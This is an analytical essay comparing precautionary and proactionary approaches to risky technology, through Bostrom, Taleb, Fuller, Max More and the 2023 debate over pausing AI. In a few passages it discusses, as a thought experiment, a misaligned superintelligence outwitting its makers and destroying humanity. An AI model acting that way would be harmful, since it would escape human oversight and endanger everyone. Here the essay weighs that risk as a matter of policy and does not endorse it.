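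By 2005 Bostrom had moved closer to putting a burden on developers in one case. He wrote that if people ever become able to build something that could wipe out humanity, such as a superintelligent machine, going ahead without first analysing the risks and adding adequate safeguards could count as "a crime against humanity". More's rule instead puts the burden of making the case on the person who wants to stop the machine.

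### Differential technological development

Bostrom doubted that governments could permanently ban a technology with large commercial potential. For some technologies, an imperfect ban is enough. The ozone layer can still recover if a few factories go on making ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation might completely defeat a ban on self-replicating robots.

Bostrom thought people had more control over the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones, an approach he called differential technological development. In biotechnology, this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

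The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the overall pace, as an invented example shows. Suppose a new weapon will arrive in ten years and the defence against it in fifteen, and in each of the five years between there is a 2% chance that somebody uses the weapon to kill everyone. The total risk is nearly 10%. Delaying all technology by five years doesn't change this risk, because the gap is still five years. If researchers switch from working on the weapon to working on the defence, so that the weapon arrives in year twelve and the defence in year thirteen, the risk falls to 2%.

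Half of this proposal would suit More, who later recommended faster defences against dangerous viruses. The other half requires someone to hold back a technology, and under his principle that person would have to justify the restriction.

The proposal also assumes that people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones in advance. One of Bostrom's own examples suggests that this is hard. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. A regulator sorting projects by purpose would probably have let this pest-control research continue.

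Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might end. In his example, someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. But he also put superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting", which is unexpected given his later reputation. He argued that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would help against other threats because it could speed up work on defences against nanotechnology. He ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely cause of sudden extinction.

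In 2002, Bostrom was arguing for an exception for a class of risks, and had not yet argued for one specific to AI. Someone who accepts his argument about trial and error could still want superintelligence as soon as possible if they think it would remove more danger than it adds.

### Fifty trials at 1%

A small risk of extinction may seem acceptable if people take it once, but the cumulative risk grows each time they repeat it. Suppose each trial of some technology has an independent 1% chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving fifty trials is then 0.99^50, or about 61%.

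| Number of trials | Chance of survival at 1% risk per trial | Chance of survival at 0.01% risk per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 36.8% |

Now suppose the accident is only a fire. Each trial earns a company $1 million and has a 1% chance of a fire that costs $20 million to repair. Over fifty trials, a fire is as likely as extinction was in the first case, at about 39%. But the company can expect to earn $50 million and lose only $10 million. After a fire, it can also rebuild, find the cause and make the next trial safer. More's approach works well for this company. An accident that kills everyone also ends all later trials, along with whatever people would have gained or learned from them.

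Taleb and colleagues built their 2014 defense of a strong but narrow form of precaution on this reasoning. They borrowed the term "ruin" from the mathematics of gambling, where a player who has lost everything can't keep playing. They argued that someone who accepts a one in ten thousand risk of ruin as a one-off has no reason to refuse the next such risk, and that if this continues, ruin eventually becomes all but certain. They concluded that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

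That conclusion is too strong. Ruin becomes certain only if the risk per trial stays high enough. If people make the technology safer after each trial, so that the risk starts at 1% and halves each time, the chance of surviving every future trial is about 98%. The number of trials also matters. In 2002, Bostrom described superintelligence as a danger that people would have to get through at some point, after which it might protect them. If that is a single trial, a 1% risk remains 1%. If every more powerful machine is a new trial, the table is a better guide.

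Taleb and colleagues agree with More to a surprising extent about risks that fall short of ruin. They credit progress to tinkering in which mistakes stay small, and they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harm. If a pedestrian steps in front of a car and dies, other pedestrians survive and may become more careful. In their words, "local failure serves as information for improvement. Global failure does not." The scale of a technology can change which approach applies. They thought a government could weigh the costs and benefits of a few nuclear reactors, but wanted precaution if nuclear power became so widespread that its risks were no longer local.

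They would probably have disliked Bostrom's plan to speed up protective technologies. They preferred to remove the source of a threat, because adding something new to a complicated system tends to create unforeseen dangers. Bostrom thought that removal was often impossible, since somebody would build the dangerous technology anyway. If he was right, refusing to develop a defence only leaves people exposed.

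### The cost of delay in "Astronomical Waste"

More complained that supporters of precaution ignore what people lose by waiting, but Bostrom took this loss seriously. The subtitle of *Astronomical Waste* (2003) is "The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development", and he thought the loss was far greater than More did. He argued that very advanced technology could let an enormous number of people live happily across the reachable universe, so every year of delay prevents a vast number of good lives.

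Bostrom nevertheless concluded that a standard utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should care much more about safety than speed, because a delay loses only a small part of the future and extinction loses all of it. Suppose the good future would last one billion years, with every year equally valuable. Starting ten million years late would lose 1% of it, and reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 1% of it on average, so the two balance. Because galaxies last for billions of years, the future could be longer than that, which is why Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

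With the same figures, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than one in 100 million, although nobody can estimate risks that precisely. Almost any pause therefore seems worthwhile if it makes people safer, but not otherwise. The same calculation counts just as strongly against a pause that raises the total risk by more than one in 100 million, for example by delaying technology that would have protected people from an asteroid or a pandemic.

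The result also depends on giving full weight to people who may never exist. Bostrom acknowledged that the answer changes on a person-affecting view, which counts what happens to people who exist or will exist anyway, but gives no weight to creating additional people. Someone who holds this view still has strong reasons to prevent extinction, but speed also matters to them, because they have to balance the risk that people die in a global catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age before the new technology can save them.

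In 2002 Bostrom put worldwide deaths at 150,000 a day, which comes to nearly 550 million in ten years, or about 7% of a population of eight billion. Suppose, very optimistically, that some technology would have saved all of them. If every life counts equally and only living people count, a ten-year delay must reduce the risk of extinction by about seven percentage points to be worthwhile, instead of one in 100 million. If the technology would have saved only a tenth of them, the figure is 0.7 points.

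Most of the patients whom the Extropians had in mind in 2004 were already alive, so More's emphasis on the harm done by delay fits the person-affecting view better than the utilitarian one. Bostrom had noticed the tension in his earlier paper, where he wrote that if a good future must include most people now living, even a smooth transition to it eighty years later would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead. He left open whether a good future must include them, and returned to the same trade-off in 2026 when he calculated when to launch superintelligence.

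### Whether AI is such a risk

None of this reasoning gives a probability that AI will cause extinction. The argument about trial and error applies only if the first serious mistake would be final, in which case people can't rely on correcting it. In 2002, Bostrom's case for applying this argument to superintelligence was a thought experiment about a machine with the wrong goal, and the assumption that its intelligence would give it the power to act on that goal. A critic can accept everything he wrote about irreversible harm but reject the thought experiment.

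The critic can also argue that there will be warnings before an AI catastrophe. Bostrom himself noted that smaller asteroid impacts help scientists estimate the chance of a larger one. People can survive and study the mistakes of weaker AI systems, which provide the kind of evidence More wanted. How far this helps depends on whether a superintelligent system would fail in the same ways as a weaker one. The same physics applies to small and large asteroids, but a machine that can outwit its makers may fail in ways that a less capable machine couldn't.

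### An extinction story for every technology

Anyone with some imagination can describe how a technology might end the world. Opponents of gene therapy could say that a modified virus might escape and kill everyone. Supporters could answer that without genetic research, nobody will be able to stop a natural pandemic from doing the same. A rule that responds to the mere possibility of extinction would therefore forbid both allowing the research and banning it. Sunstein had made the same complaint about strong precaution in general.

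The philosopher Neil Manson raised this objection in 2002 by comparing such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. The usual reply to Pascal is that a different god might punish believers. *Final paper for PHIL321*, a student essay, quotes Manson's conclusion that the threat of a catastrophe gives people no compelling reason to adopt a remedy until they know the remedy won't cause a catastrophe too.

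The objection seriously weakens one step in the paper by Taleb and colleagues. They treated the harm of ruin as infinite because it lasts forever, and reasoned that any nonzero chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. But if both the research and the ban carry some chance of extinction, the expected harm is infinite either way, and comparing them doesn't show which is worse.

Bostrom proposed that people should maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster, and called this rule maxipok. Suppose genetic research has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction but lowers the chance of a fatal pandemic from 0.5% to 0.2%. The total risk is about 0.3% with the research and 0.5% without it, so under maxipok people should do the research. He rejected maximin, which considers only the worst case. Some risk of extinction remains whatever anyone does,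 so the worst case is always extinction, and maximin would favour enjoying the present over reducing the risk.

Maxipok still requires probabilities, and a made-up story doesn't come with one, so a second reply is to leave such stories out. Bostrom excluded supervolcanoes, solar flares and several other hazards from his list of sudden extinctions because he thought them too unlikely to destroy humanity. Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, observed that philosophers enjoy inventing gods with strange motives, but that safety engineers at nuclear power plants, who have to ask what could make a particular pump fail, don't have that luxury.

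Taleb and colleagues answered a similar objection, that their logic would require people to act as if the Loch Ness monster existed because nobody has disproved it. They replied that the monster could at worst harm people at Loch Ness. This is true, but it addresses the size of the harm and not the lack of evidence, so their reasoning would still call for precautions against an equally unsupported monster that could destroy the world.

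The case Taleb and colleagues made against genetically modified crops shows the difficulty. They argued that modified plants spread uncontrollably, that farmers grow single varieties over huge areas, and that nobody can foresee all the effects. The Parrott Lab, a plant science laboratory at the University of Georgia, understood them to mean that one modified crop would replace all others and a new disease would then starve humanity. It objected that this scenario "totally ignores biological realities and constraints". Taleb and colleagues had anticipated complaints about their lack of biological training, and wrote that nobody asks an expert on the odds of roulette whether he is a carpenter. But the odds depend on how the wheel is built, so somebody has to check it, and biologists are best placed to say whether a harmful gene could spread through the world's food supply.

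### How probable the risk must be

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He criticised the journal *Nature* for dismissing existential risk from AI as fearmongering when leading scientists in the field were worried about it. Because wrongly dismissing the risk could lead to eight billion deaths, he thought the burden of proof falls more heavily on those who want to dismiss it.

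Expert concern is a better guide than imagination to which risks to take seriously, and it helps to separate AI from the Loch Ness monster. It isn't decisive, because major figures disagree, as Price acknowledged. He also moved from one threshold to another. A very small probability may justify studying a risk, but stopping a technology may require a larger one. Bostrom was more careful about this in 2002. He thought it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster from all causes below 25%, but added that even about 1% would merit "very serious attention". Attention can mean research, which More would not have opposed.

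Price suggested commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. A one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people means an expected 800 deaths. If advanced AI could prevent 1% of the world's 150,000 daily deaths, waiting one day to meet this standard would result in 1,500 preventable deaths. Someone who also counts future generations would set the limit much lower, but Price's comparison leaves out the harm caused by delay, the same omission More objected to in the precautionary principle.

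Both sides would also have to agree on an estimate. Price recalled that before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the rate at about one in 100. Further launches could show which figure was more accurate. If a machine might kill everyone, people would have to settle that kind of disagreement before first turning it on.

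## Steve Fuller's proactionary politics

More wrote a procedure that people of any party could use to judge restrictions. Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, thought it could become the creed of one side in a new political conflict. He works on social epistemology, the study of how people should organise the pursuit of knowledge. Fuller kept More's preference for experiment and his burden of proof, but disagreed with him about liberty, the state and who should bear the risks.

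### Up and down instead of left and right

The words "left" and "right" come from the seating plan of the French National Assembly after the revolution of 1789, when supporters of the king and the Church sat to the right of the president. Fuller (2012), in *The Future of Ideological Conflict*, a column for Project Syndicate, took falling voter turnout as a sign that this division might be obsolete. He suggested that people would divide over risk instead. Precautionary policymakers try to prevent the worst outcomes, and proactionary ones pursue the best opportunities. Both of the old sides would split, and the halves would recombine:

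| | Precautionary ("down") | Proactionary ("up") |
|---|---|---|
| From the old right | Traditionalists | Libertarians |
| From the old left | Communitarians | Technocrats |

Fuller called the new sides "down" and "up" because the first looks to the earth and the second to the heavens. In a 2014 Breakthrough Institute interview, *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One*, he traced the image to FM-2030, an Iranian futurist who thought that if the earth became overpopulated, people should settle elsewhere in space.

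In Fuller's account, precautionary people want a smaller human population that makes less impact on the planet, while proactionary people welcome a growing one as "a series of experiments in living, regardless of outcomes". Neither side believes in the classic welfare state, which promised that people could have children as they pleased and that the children would be secure. Fuller's description of the precautionary side fits some environmentalists but probably not most supporters of precaution. For example, a farm worker who wants a manufacturer to test its pesticide may have no opinion about population size.

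Fuller and Veronika Lipińska, of Warwick's law department, expanded the argument in the first chapter of *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). The journal *Sociology* ran a symposium on the book, with reviews by the philosopher Michael Hauskeller (2015) and the sociologist Daniel Chernilo (2016), and a joint review by Matthew David and Dora Meredith (2016). David and Meredith doubted that the proposed division was new. They pointed out that the left has always included both romantic socialists and technocrats, and that politicians have long offered growth as a substitute for redistribution. They accepted that machines able to print food, medicine and houses for everyone would abolish left and right, but until somebody builds such machines, people will go on arguing about who gets what.

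Fuller admitted in 2012 that both attitudes were still marginal in mainstream politics. His proposed alliance of libertarians and technocrats also looks fragile, because the two groups may agree about gene therapy but disagree about whether the government should pay for it.

Fuller's scheme also has difficulty with the AI exception. Someone who wants life extension but also restraint on advanced AI is both up and down on his axis. More's procedure can, in principle, accommodate this position because it requires a separate comparison for each technology. Holbrook and Briggle's finding that the two principles differ mainly by degree also casts doubt on Fuller's scheme, because people rarely form parties around a difference of degree.

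### Playing God

Fuller and Lipińska open their book by comparing modern progress to a pyramid scheme, in which members succeed only by recruiting others to keep it going. In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, Fuller acknowledged that this psychology lay behind the recent financial crash, but he thought it had worked over longer periods. The comparison is more damaging than he seems to have intended, because the last people to join a pyramid scheme lose their money, and they usually join because somebody misled them about the odds.

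The book's second chapter gives a religious reason for taking risks. Fuller and Lipińska accept "playing God", often an accusation against scientists, as a description of what humans are for. They reason that people can understand nature because human minds resemble the mind that created it, and that people may therefore take over the work of creation and improve on it, starting with themselves. They call this "theomimesis", the imitation of God.

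The blog review *God's a Hedge fund Manager, and I'm a Lab Rat*, from Utopia or Dystopia, traces their idea to the medieval theologian Duns Scotus. Earlier theologians had mostly held that God is unlike anything people experience, but Scotus narrowed this gap. Once people think of God's powers as greater versions of their own, they can imagine acquiring them.

In an admiring review, Scalambrino (2014), a philosopher at the University of Dallas, distinguished a strong version of theomimesis from a weak one. In the strong version, God's intellect differs from a human's only in degree, and in the weak version it differs in kind. He also noted that people might discover how nature works locally without being able to understand how their discoveries affect the wider ecology. Many supporters of precaution worry about this. For example, a biologist may know what a modified gene does inside a plant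 but not how the plant will affect a forest.

Max More defended innovation mainly by its results, such as longer and healthier lives, so a critic can answer him by showing that a particular technology does more harm than good. This answer is much weaker against Fuller's theological argument, because if people have a duty to become more like God, failing to advance is wrong even when it prevents harm.

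But only readers who share the theology will accept the duty, and many Christians don't share it. David and Meredith described several other ways in which believers have understood God. In one, God lives in nature, and people are stewards whom he punishes for damaging it. Such a believer has a religious reason for precaution. David and Meredith concluded that with so many options, none is "imperative". The philosopher Robert Frodeman (2020), in *Blank and Pitiless*, objected that Fuller's God knows and manipulates everything but does not care for everyone. He also thought Fuller oversold the benefits of technology and underestimated its dangers.

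### Eugenics and the ownership of genes

The third chapter of Fuller and Lipińska (2014), *Proactionary Biology*, has the subtitle "recovering the science of eugenics". They explain that they study history to find moments when people could have chosen differently, so that people today can take up an option that was passed over. They have in mind the Fabians in Britain and the Progressives in the United States, early twentieth-century reformers who combined eugenics with support for a stronger state. Fuller said, half in jest, that their policies would have bred "natural born liberals".

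But in the twentieth century, U.S. states sterilised about 60,000 people under eugenic laws, many of which passed with Progressive support. Fuller and Lipińska therefore need to explain what would prevent this from happening again and how their own eugenics differs from the Nazis'.

They write, "Yes, this is eugenics", but reject both the old authoritarian kind and a free market in "designer babies". Fuller returned to the subject in *Progressive eugenics is hardly history* (2018), after the British journalist Toby Young resigned from a public appointment, partly over his favourable writing about "progressive eugenics". Fuller conceded that in one sense eugenics deserves its toxic reputation.

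Carl Elliott, a professor of bioethics whose review Scalambrino quotes, wrote that Fuller and his co-author showed little awareness of how their plans might sound to disabled people or ethnic minorities. He mentioned the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. For him the main issue was "who exactly is expected to take those risks, and under what circumstances".

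*Utopia or Dystopia* also objects on practical grounds that thousands of genes influence a trait such as intelligence, so changing them is difficult and may cause other problems, perhaps including a higher risk of schizophrenia. The review also criticizes Fuller and Lipińska for barely discussing protections for children, although eugenics has traditionally been about reproduction. This omission matters because a child can't consent to changes its parents make before birth.

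In the fourth chapter, Fuller and Lipińska set out a legal framework that gives citizens a right, and perhaps a duty, to take part in science. They argued against the European Commission, which based its policy of "responsible innovation" partly on the precautionary principle. They complained that officials always ask who will be harmed before asking who will benefit, regardless of how many people are in each group. They thought this was humane only if the worst thing that can happen to people is a disruption of their usual way of life. The complaint is fair where officials ignore the benefits, but some harms, such as a patient's death, are worse than disruption.

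Their most original legal proposal is "hedgenetics", a collective right to own genes combined with a duty to look after them. A patent usually gives exclusive rights to the inventor, so the person who supplied the genes may get nothing. Fuller and Lipińska would allow gene patents but give them to people who carry the genes. Suppose 5,000 people share a rare gene that protects them from heart disease, and a company uses it to develop a drug. Under hedgenetics, the company would have to pay them for permission.

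Two reviewers, David and Meredith, asked why shared genes should count as intellectual property if the point is to keep companies from privatizing them. Another reviewer, Scalambrino, worried that legislators would have to allow gene patents before deciding who may own them, and that companies might take control of the process in between. Fuller and Lipińska answer that without patents, there are no laws to invoke when somebody abuses genetic information. But legislators could outlaw the abuse without creating patents.

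The fifth and last chapter is the proactionary manifesto. Fuller said it was about how the public might become "scientifically enfranchised", meaning that people would see themselves as participants in science in their everyday lives. He presented it as a possible fourth stage in the growth of an American proactionary state, after the Progressive movement, Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, and the Great Society of the 1960s, when the federal government openly experimented with social policy. These precedents are surprising for a principle that came out of the Extropy Institute, since all three enlarged the power of central government.

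### The proactionary welfare state

Fuller tried to interest the centre-left in his programme. He wrote *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State* (2014) for a handbook published by Policy Network, a think tank led by the former Labour minister Peter Mandelson. The handbook appeared at a conference that the Dutch Labour Party hosted in Amsterdam that April.

Fuller blamed the welfare state's poor image partly on the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls had argued that people who didn't know their place in society would want to make sure their fate was not too bad, even if this limited how well anyone could do. Fuller thought this taught people to approach uncertainty with fear instead of hope. He wanted governments to take the proactionary principle as their default and to encourage as much risk-taking as earlier generations had accepted. He also wanted them to get better at monitoring the results,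 publishing them and compensating people who suffer.

Fuller wrote elsewhere that such a state would act like "a venture capitalist writ large". He called the result "securitized risk taking" in the academic version of his 2012 argument, excerpted in Multiverse Minutiae's *Proactionaries vs. Precautionaries* (2021). The phrase suggests finance, where investors pool many risks so that no single loss ruins anyone.

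To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a government funds 20 experimental treatments at $50 million each, for a total of $1 billion. Eighteen fail and injure 400 people, and two succeed and produce benefits worth $5 billion. The government pays each injured person $1 million, which costs $400 million and leaves society with a net gain of $3.6 billion. A more cautious government that approved none of the treatments would have injured nobody but would have lost both cures.

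Fuller's proposal is an attractive answer to part of the precautionary case. Critics of new technology often complain that companies keep the profits while other people bear the harm, and Fuller's state would transfer some of the gains to the victims. But this works only if people can identify the victims and agree on what their injuries are worth, and if the government remains willing to pay once the successes are taken for granted and the failures have become embarrassing.

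Fuller is harsher on the risk-takers themselves. He wanted to rethink the "social safety net" so that people "are not protected from the worst consequences of their actions" but receive recognition for having done what they could. *Utopia or Dystopia* compares the honour he and Lipińska would give to people who sacrifice themselves for research with the honour given to soldiers. If a volunteer loses the use of her legs in a trial, it isn't clear how much she would get in money and care and how much in honour.

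Fuller also argued that people's values adapt to new technology. He wrote that opponents of the car were right that it would pollute the air and separate people from nature, but that later generations preferred speed and convenience to horses. He added that catalytic converters and tighter pollution laws had dealt with the worst problems. But those laws were restrictions, and they came after many people had breathed the fumes. His argument about adaptation also leaves out people who don't survive to adapt.

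### Fuller and More compared

In his Breakthrough interview, Fuller described the proactionary principle as the overall rule for innovation, with precaution as a side constraint. He put the burden of proof on whoever wants to enforce precaution in a particular case. Max More could agree with all of this, though he and Fuller differ on most other questions.

| | More | Fuller |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty | The individual's freedom to innovate has priority | The state may use coercion for a positive goal |
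| Role of the state | Distrusts central control and prefers liability | Invests in risky projects and arranges compensation |
| Consent | People make their own informed trade-offs where feasible | Contracts with volunteers, but perhaps also a duty to take part |
| Who bears the risk | Mainly those who choose it, with producers liable for harm to others | Potentially the whole population |
| Forecasts | An explicit and objective procedure | Tolerates biased estimates that get projects finished |

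Fuller told the Breakthrough Institute that he has "no principled objection to the coercive exercise of power" if those who use it propose a positive goal by which others can judge them. More's principle reflects a fear that rulers with a positive goal will do great damage before anyone can judge them. Fuller thought the libertarian ideal of "morphological freedom", the right to change one's own body, was too limited to transform society. A commenter on his welfare-state essay drew the opposite conclusion, that people who want to bear the real consequences of their own risks need autonomy and should give up the welfare state.

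Fuller and More are closest on consent in a plan for "seasteading" that Fuller described in the *Guardian* in 2013. Ships outside a country's territorial waters would host experiments that review boards on land would probably reject. Volunteers would sign private contracts after vetting, and Fuller insisted that the organisers publish all the results, good or bad. There is little in this plan that More would object to, provided the volunteers understood the risks.

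Fuller relied much less on consent in his other examples. He counted the Great Society's busing programme, which moved children between schools to mix them by class and race, as part of the proactionary tradition, although the children had not volunteered. When Facebook manipulated the news feeds of 700,000 users to study their emotions, he thought the problem was mainly rhetorical. He guessed, perhaps correctly, that most users would have welcomed the research if Facebook had promised to share the findings with them, but Facebook had not asked them.

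His view of testing makes consent harder still. He argued that laboratory experiments, simulations and clinical trials provide only a map, and that for technologies combining several fields "only the 'real world' can provide an adequate testing ground". In that case everyone who lives near the test takes part in it, whether or not they have consented. Compensation partly makes up for this, but it creates a new problem. If a government offers $50,000 to people who will accept a dangerous treatment, most of the volunteers will probably be people who badly need the money.

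Fuller was also much more relaxed than More about honest forecasting. He observed that promoters of large engineering projects overestimate the benefits, and claimed that this "compensates for an underestimation of the costs". But the two errors add up, since both make the project look better. Suppose a tunnel costs $10 billion and brings benefits worth $8 billion, but its promoters put the cost at $7 billion and the benefits at $12 billion. The project then loses $2 billion instead of gaining the promised $5 billion. Fuller's defence was that such projects at least get done, whereas More's rules on forecasting are meant to stop them.

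More's principle therefore limits innovators in ways that Fuller's does not, because More asks them to show their evidence and compare the alternatives. Fuller mostly asks them to be brave and to pay for any damage they cause. He told the Breakthrough Institute that the difference between the proactionary and precautionary sides "boils down to an attitude of optimism" or pessimism about people's competence in managing risk. An optimist of this kind has chosen a side before looking at the particular case.

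### Fuller's objection to Bostrom

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the same year as *The Proactionary Imperative*. Fuller responded with the essay *Why Superintelligence May Not Help Us Think about Existential Risks — or Transhumanism*. The Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with existential risk, published it on its blog on 18 September 2014. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published it.

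Fuller found Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit", because it "treats risk as a threat rather than as an opportunity". He complained that Bostrom concentrated on preventing the worst outcome and neglected what a superintelligence might make possible. He thought a catastrophe was much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it, and he recommended the approach of Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist at the RAND Corporation who asked how the survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild. Fuller credited this kind of planning with peacetime benefits, including the internet, which he described as a way for scientists to keep communicating under attack.

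In a second essay for the IEET, Fuller imagined a war that kills 25% to 50% of the world's population. The survivors could learn from their predecessors' mistakes, much as countries that industrialised late could copy what had worked elsewhere. He preferred "maintainable" systems, which users can easily repair after an unforeseen disaster, to "reliable" ones, built to withstand every disaster their designers foresaw.

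Much of this is sensible advice for disasters that people survive. A town that can repair its own water supply will probably cope better after an earthquake or a war. But the advice applies only to losses that Bostrom labelled "endurable" in his grid, or to those that are terminal just for some places, because even maintainable systems need people alive to maintain them.

The Cold War is also weaker evidence than Fuller suggested. He argued that it "succeeded on its own terms" because the worst scenarios never happened. But governments were trying to prevent those scenarios, through deterrence and later arms control, and they may have been lucky. Fuller's argument shows that preparing for a disaster can be useful even if the disaster never comes, but not that preparation is better than prevention, and governments can do both.

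Fuller praised "antifragility", Nassim Taleb's term for the ability to benefit from shocks. Taleb is an awkward ally for him, given what Taleb and his colleagues wrote about ruin in the same year.

In the second essay, Fuller answered more directly that total extinction is beyond human powers. He wrote that people aren't strong enough to build a weapon that could kill everyone, but can recover from their other mistakes. If he is right, Bostrom's argument about trial and error doesn't apply. But Fuller offered little evidence, and Bostrom was worried about a machine that becomes far more capable than its makers. The limits of human power don't determine what such a machine could do.

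Fuller's remaining, more philosophical objection was that Bostrom separated humans sharply from machines, although transhumanists expect the two to merge. He argued that being human means having a certain kind of mind, which might do better in something other than the body of an ape. He saw the real danger as people adapting their preferences to whatever future seems likely, though he admitted that people who fail to survive such a change may judge it differently from those who do.

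This could make the replacement of *Homo sapiens* acceptable if the successors carried on human thought and culture, but not in Bostrom's scenario, where a machine turns the planet into paper clips and preserves nothing that Fuller valued. To reassure a worried reader, Fuller would have to show that advanced AI is likely to carry on human thought and culture. His expectations for AI in 2014 were fairly modest. He predicted "android companions" for the elderly and did not expect more intelligent machines to hurt people's job prospects much.

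### Compensation after extinction

In his Breakthrough interview, Fuller contrasted people who see "irreversible loss" with people who think of "compensation for damages". The contrast doesn't hold even for one death, because if a volunteer dies in a trial, the government can compensate her family but not her. In Futures Podcast's *Transhumanism and Risk w/ Prof. Steve Fuller*, he pointed out that when somebody dies during a transhumanist treatment, the people still alive probably learn a lot. That is true, and it may comfort a volunteer who wanted to contribute to medicine, but the knowledge, like the money, goes to survivors.

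Extinction leaves no one to receive compensation or learn from the failure. It also removes the legacy that Fuller thought could give a life value after it ended, unless some successor inherits it. In the example of the 20 treatments, the government used the gains from two successes to pay for 18 failures. If one of the failures kills everyone, there is no government to pay and no later success to fund the payments.

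Fuller described humanity as a seasoned gambler who keeps raising the stakes but "loses affordably", which suggests a limit to the proactionary principle. Such a gambler would refuse any bet that risked losing everything, or at least demand extraordinary odds. Fuller could therefore have accepted special restraint on a technology that threatened extinction without giving up his principle, but he avoided the question by denying that such a technology was possible.

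One could also compensate people in advance, as employers do when they pay more for dangerous work. Suppose the developers of a superintelligence estimate a 1% chance that it will kill everyone, and the average person would accept that risk for $10,000. Paying eight billion people would cost $80 trillion, which is most of the world's annual output. The developers might promise to pay later out of the wealth the machine creates, but people would receive that money only if the machine proved safe, when they no longer needed compensation for the danger.

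Some people would refuse to take part at any price. They can stay out of a drug trial, but nobody can stay out of an experiment that might kill everyone, so the developers would have to abandon it or override the refusals. Fuller accepts coercion for a positive goal, so he could justify overriding them, but Max More would find that much harder.

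## More's application of the principle to AI and David Wood's reply

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought this far too little and wanted a complete shutdown. More opposed both, first in "Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress" and then in "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity", where he applied the proactionary principle to AI. David Wood, a transhumanist who wants people to steer the development of AI, replied on his blog on 23 June 2023, and More answered him there three days later.

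### More and Bailey against a pause

More's first essay was mainly about the moratorium, which he called "a terrible idea". *AI Apocalypse* (Cannon, 2023) summarised his reasons. More doubted that China and Russia would comply, and thought they might use the time to get ahead. He preferred to let companies keep some of their research confidential, so that bad actors would not catch up too quickly.

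He also warned of a "hardware overhang". Chips keep improving during a pause, so when it ends, a laboratory can build a much larger system in one step and skip the intermediate ones from which people would have learned. This argument is weak against the letter's proposed six-month pause but much stronger against a long moratorium. If the computing power a laboratory can afford doubles every year, the first system after a six-month pause can use 1.4 times as much as before, and the first one after a five-year pause can use 32 times as much.

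A pause would also delay medical research and work on life extension. Supporters of AI still stressed this kind of loss in the January 2026 debate. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* reports that participants spoke of the existential risk of not building AI.

More did accept some caution in the first essay. He opposed connecting powerful AI to potentially dangerous systems, wanted companies to be reasonably transparent, and favoured special-purpose AI over general AI. The last preference is surprising for an opponent of restraint, because if a program that only designs drugs can provide many of the medical benefits, people lose less by waiting for a general superintelligence. More seems to have meant it as advice to developers, though, and did not ask anyone to enforce it.

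Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason* and a keynote contributor to the 2004 summit, also opposed the pause. *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (Bailey, 2023) opens with failed predictions. The philosopher Bertrand Russell said in 1963 that the odds were about three to one against humanity surviving the century. The biologist Paul Ehrlich expected hundreds of millions of people to starve in the 1970s, and S. Dillon Ripley of the Smithsonian Institution expected three quarters of animal species to die out before 2000. More made the same point about prophecies of disaster in general, and wanted strong evidence before anyone took a new one seriously.

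This record shows that experts can badly overestimate famine and the loss of species. It is weaker evidence about human extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction. Having survived is also only limited evidence that the danger was small. Russell put the chance of survival at about 25%. If someone else had put it at 95%, survival would have been nearly four times as likely on their estimate as on his. Our survival therefore counts against Russell's estimate but doesn't prove it wrong. It is also evidence about nuclear war, so it shows very little about AI.

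Bailey also argued that the letter required nearly perfect foresight, because its signatories wanted laboratories to develop powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. That goes too far, since engineers can be confident in a bridge without foreseeing everything that will happen to it. But he was right that the letter put the burden of proof on developers, as the Wingspread participants had done with chemicals.

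He preferred the approach of OpenAI, the maker of GPT-4. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to release weaker versions first to minimise "'one shot to get it right' scenarios". Bailey also quoted Robin Hanson, another veteran of the Extropian conferences, who asked why anyone should design controls before knowing how future systems would fail. An undated article in Reason traces this idea to the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who had criticised precaution as a demand for trial without error.

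The economist Joshua Gans has since given the argument a more formal basis. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, explains his view that laboratories can't discover most of the social harms of AI before release. If a harm shows up only in use, people learn nothing about it by waiting, and adopting AI sooner brings forward both the benefits and the discovery of the harm. His examples are misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers, all of which people would survive and could respond to.

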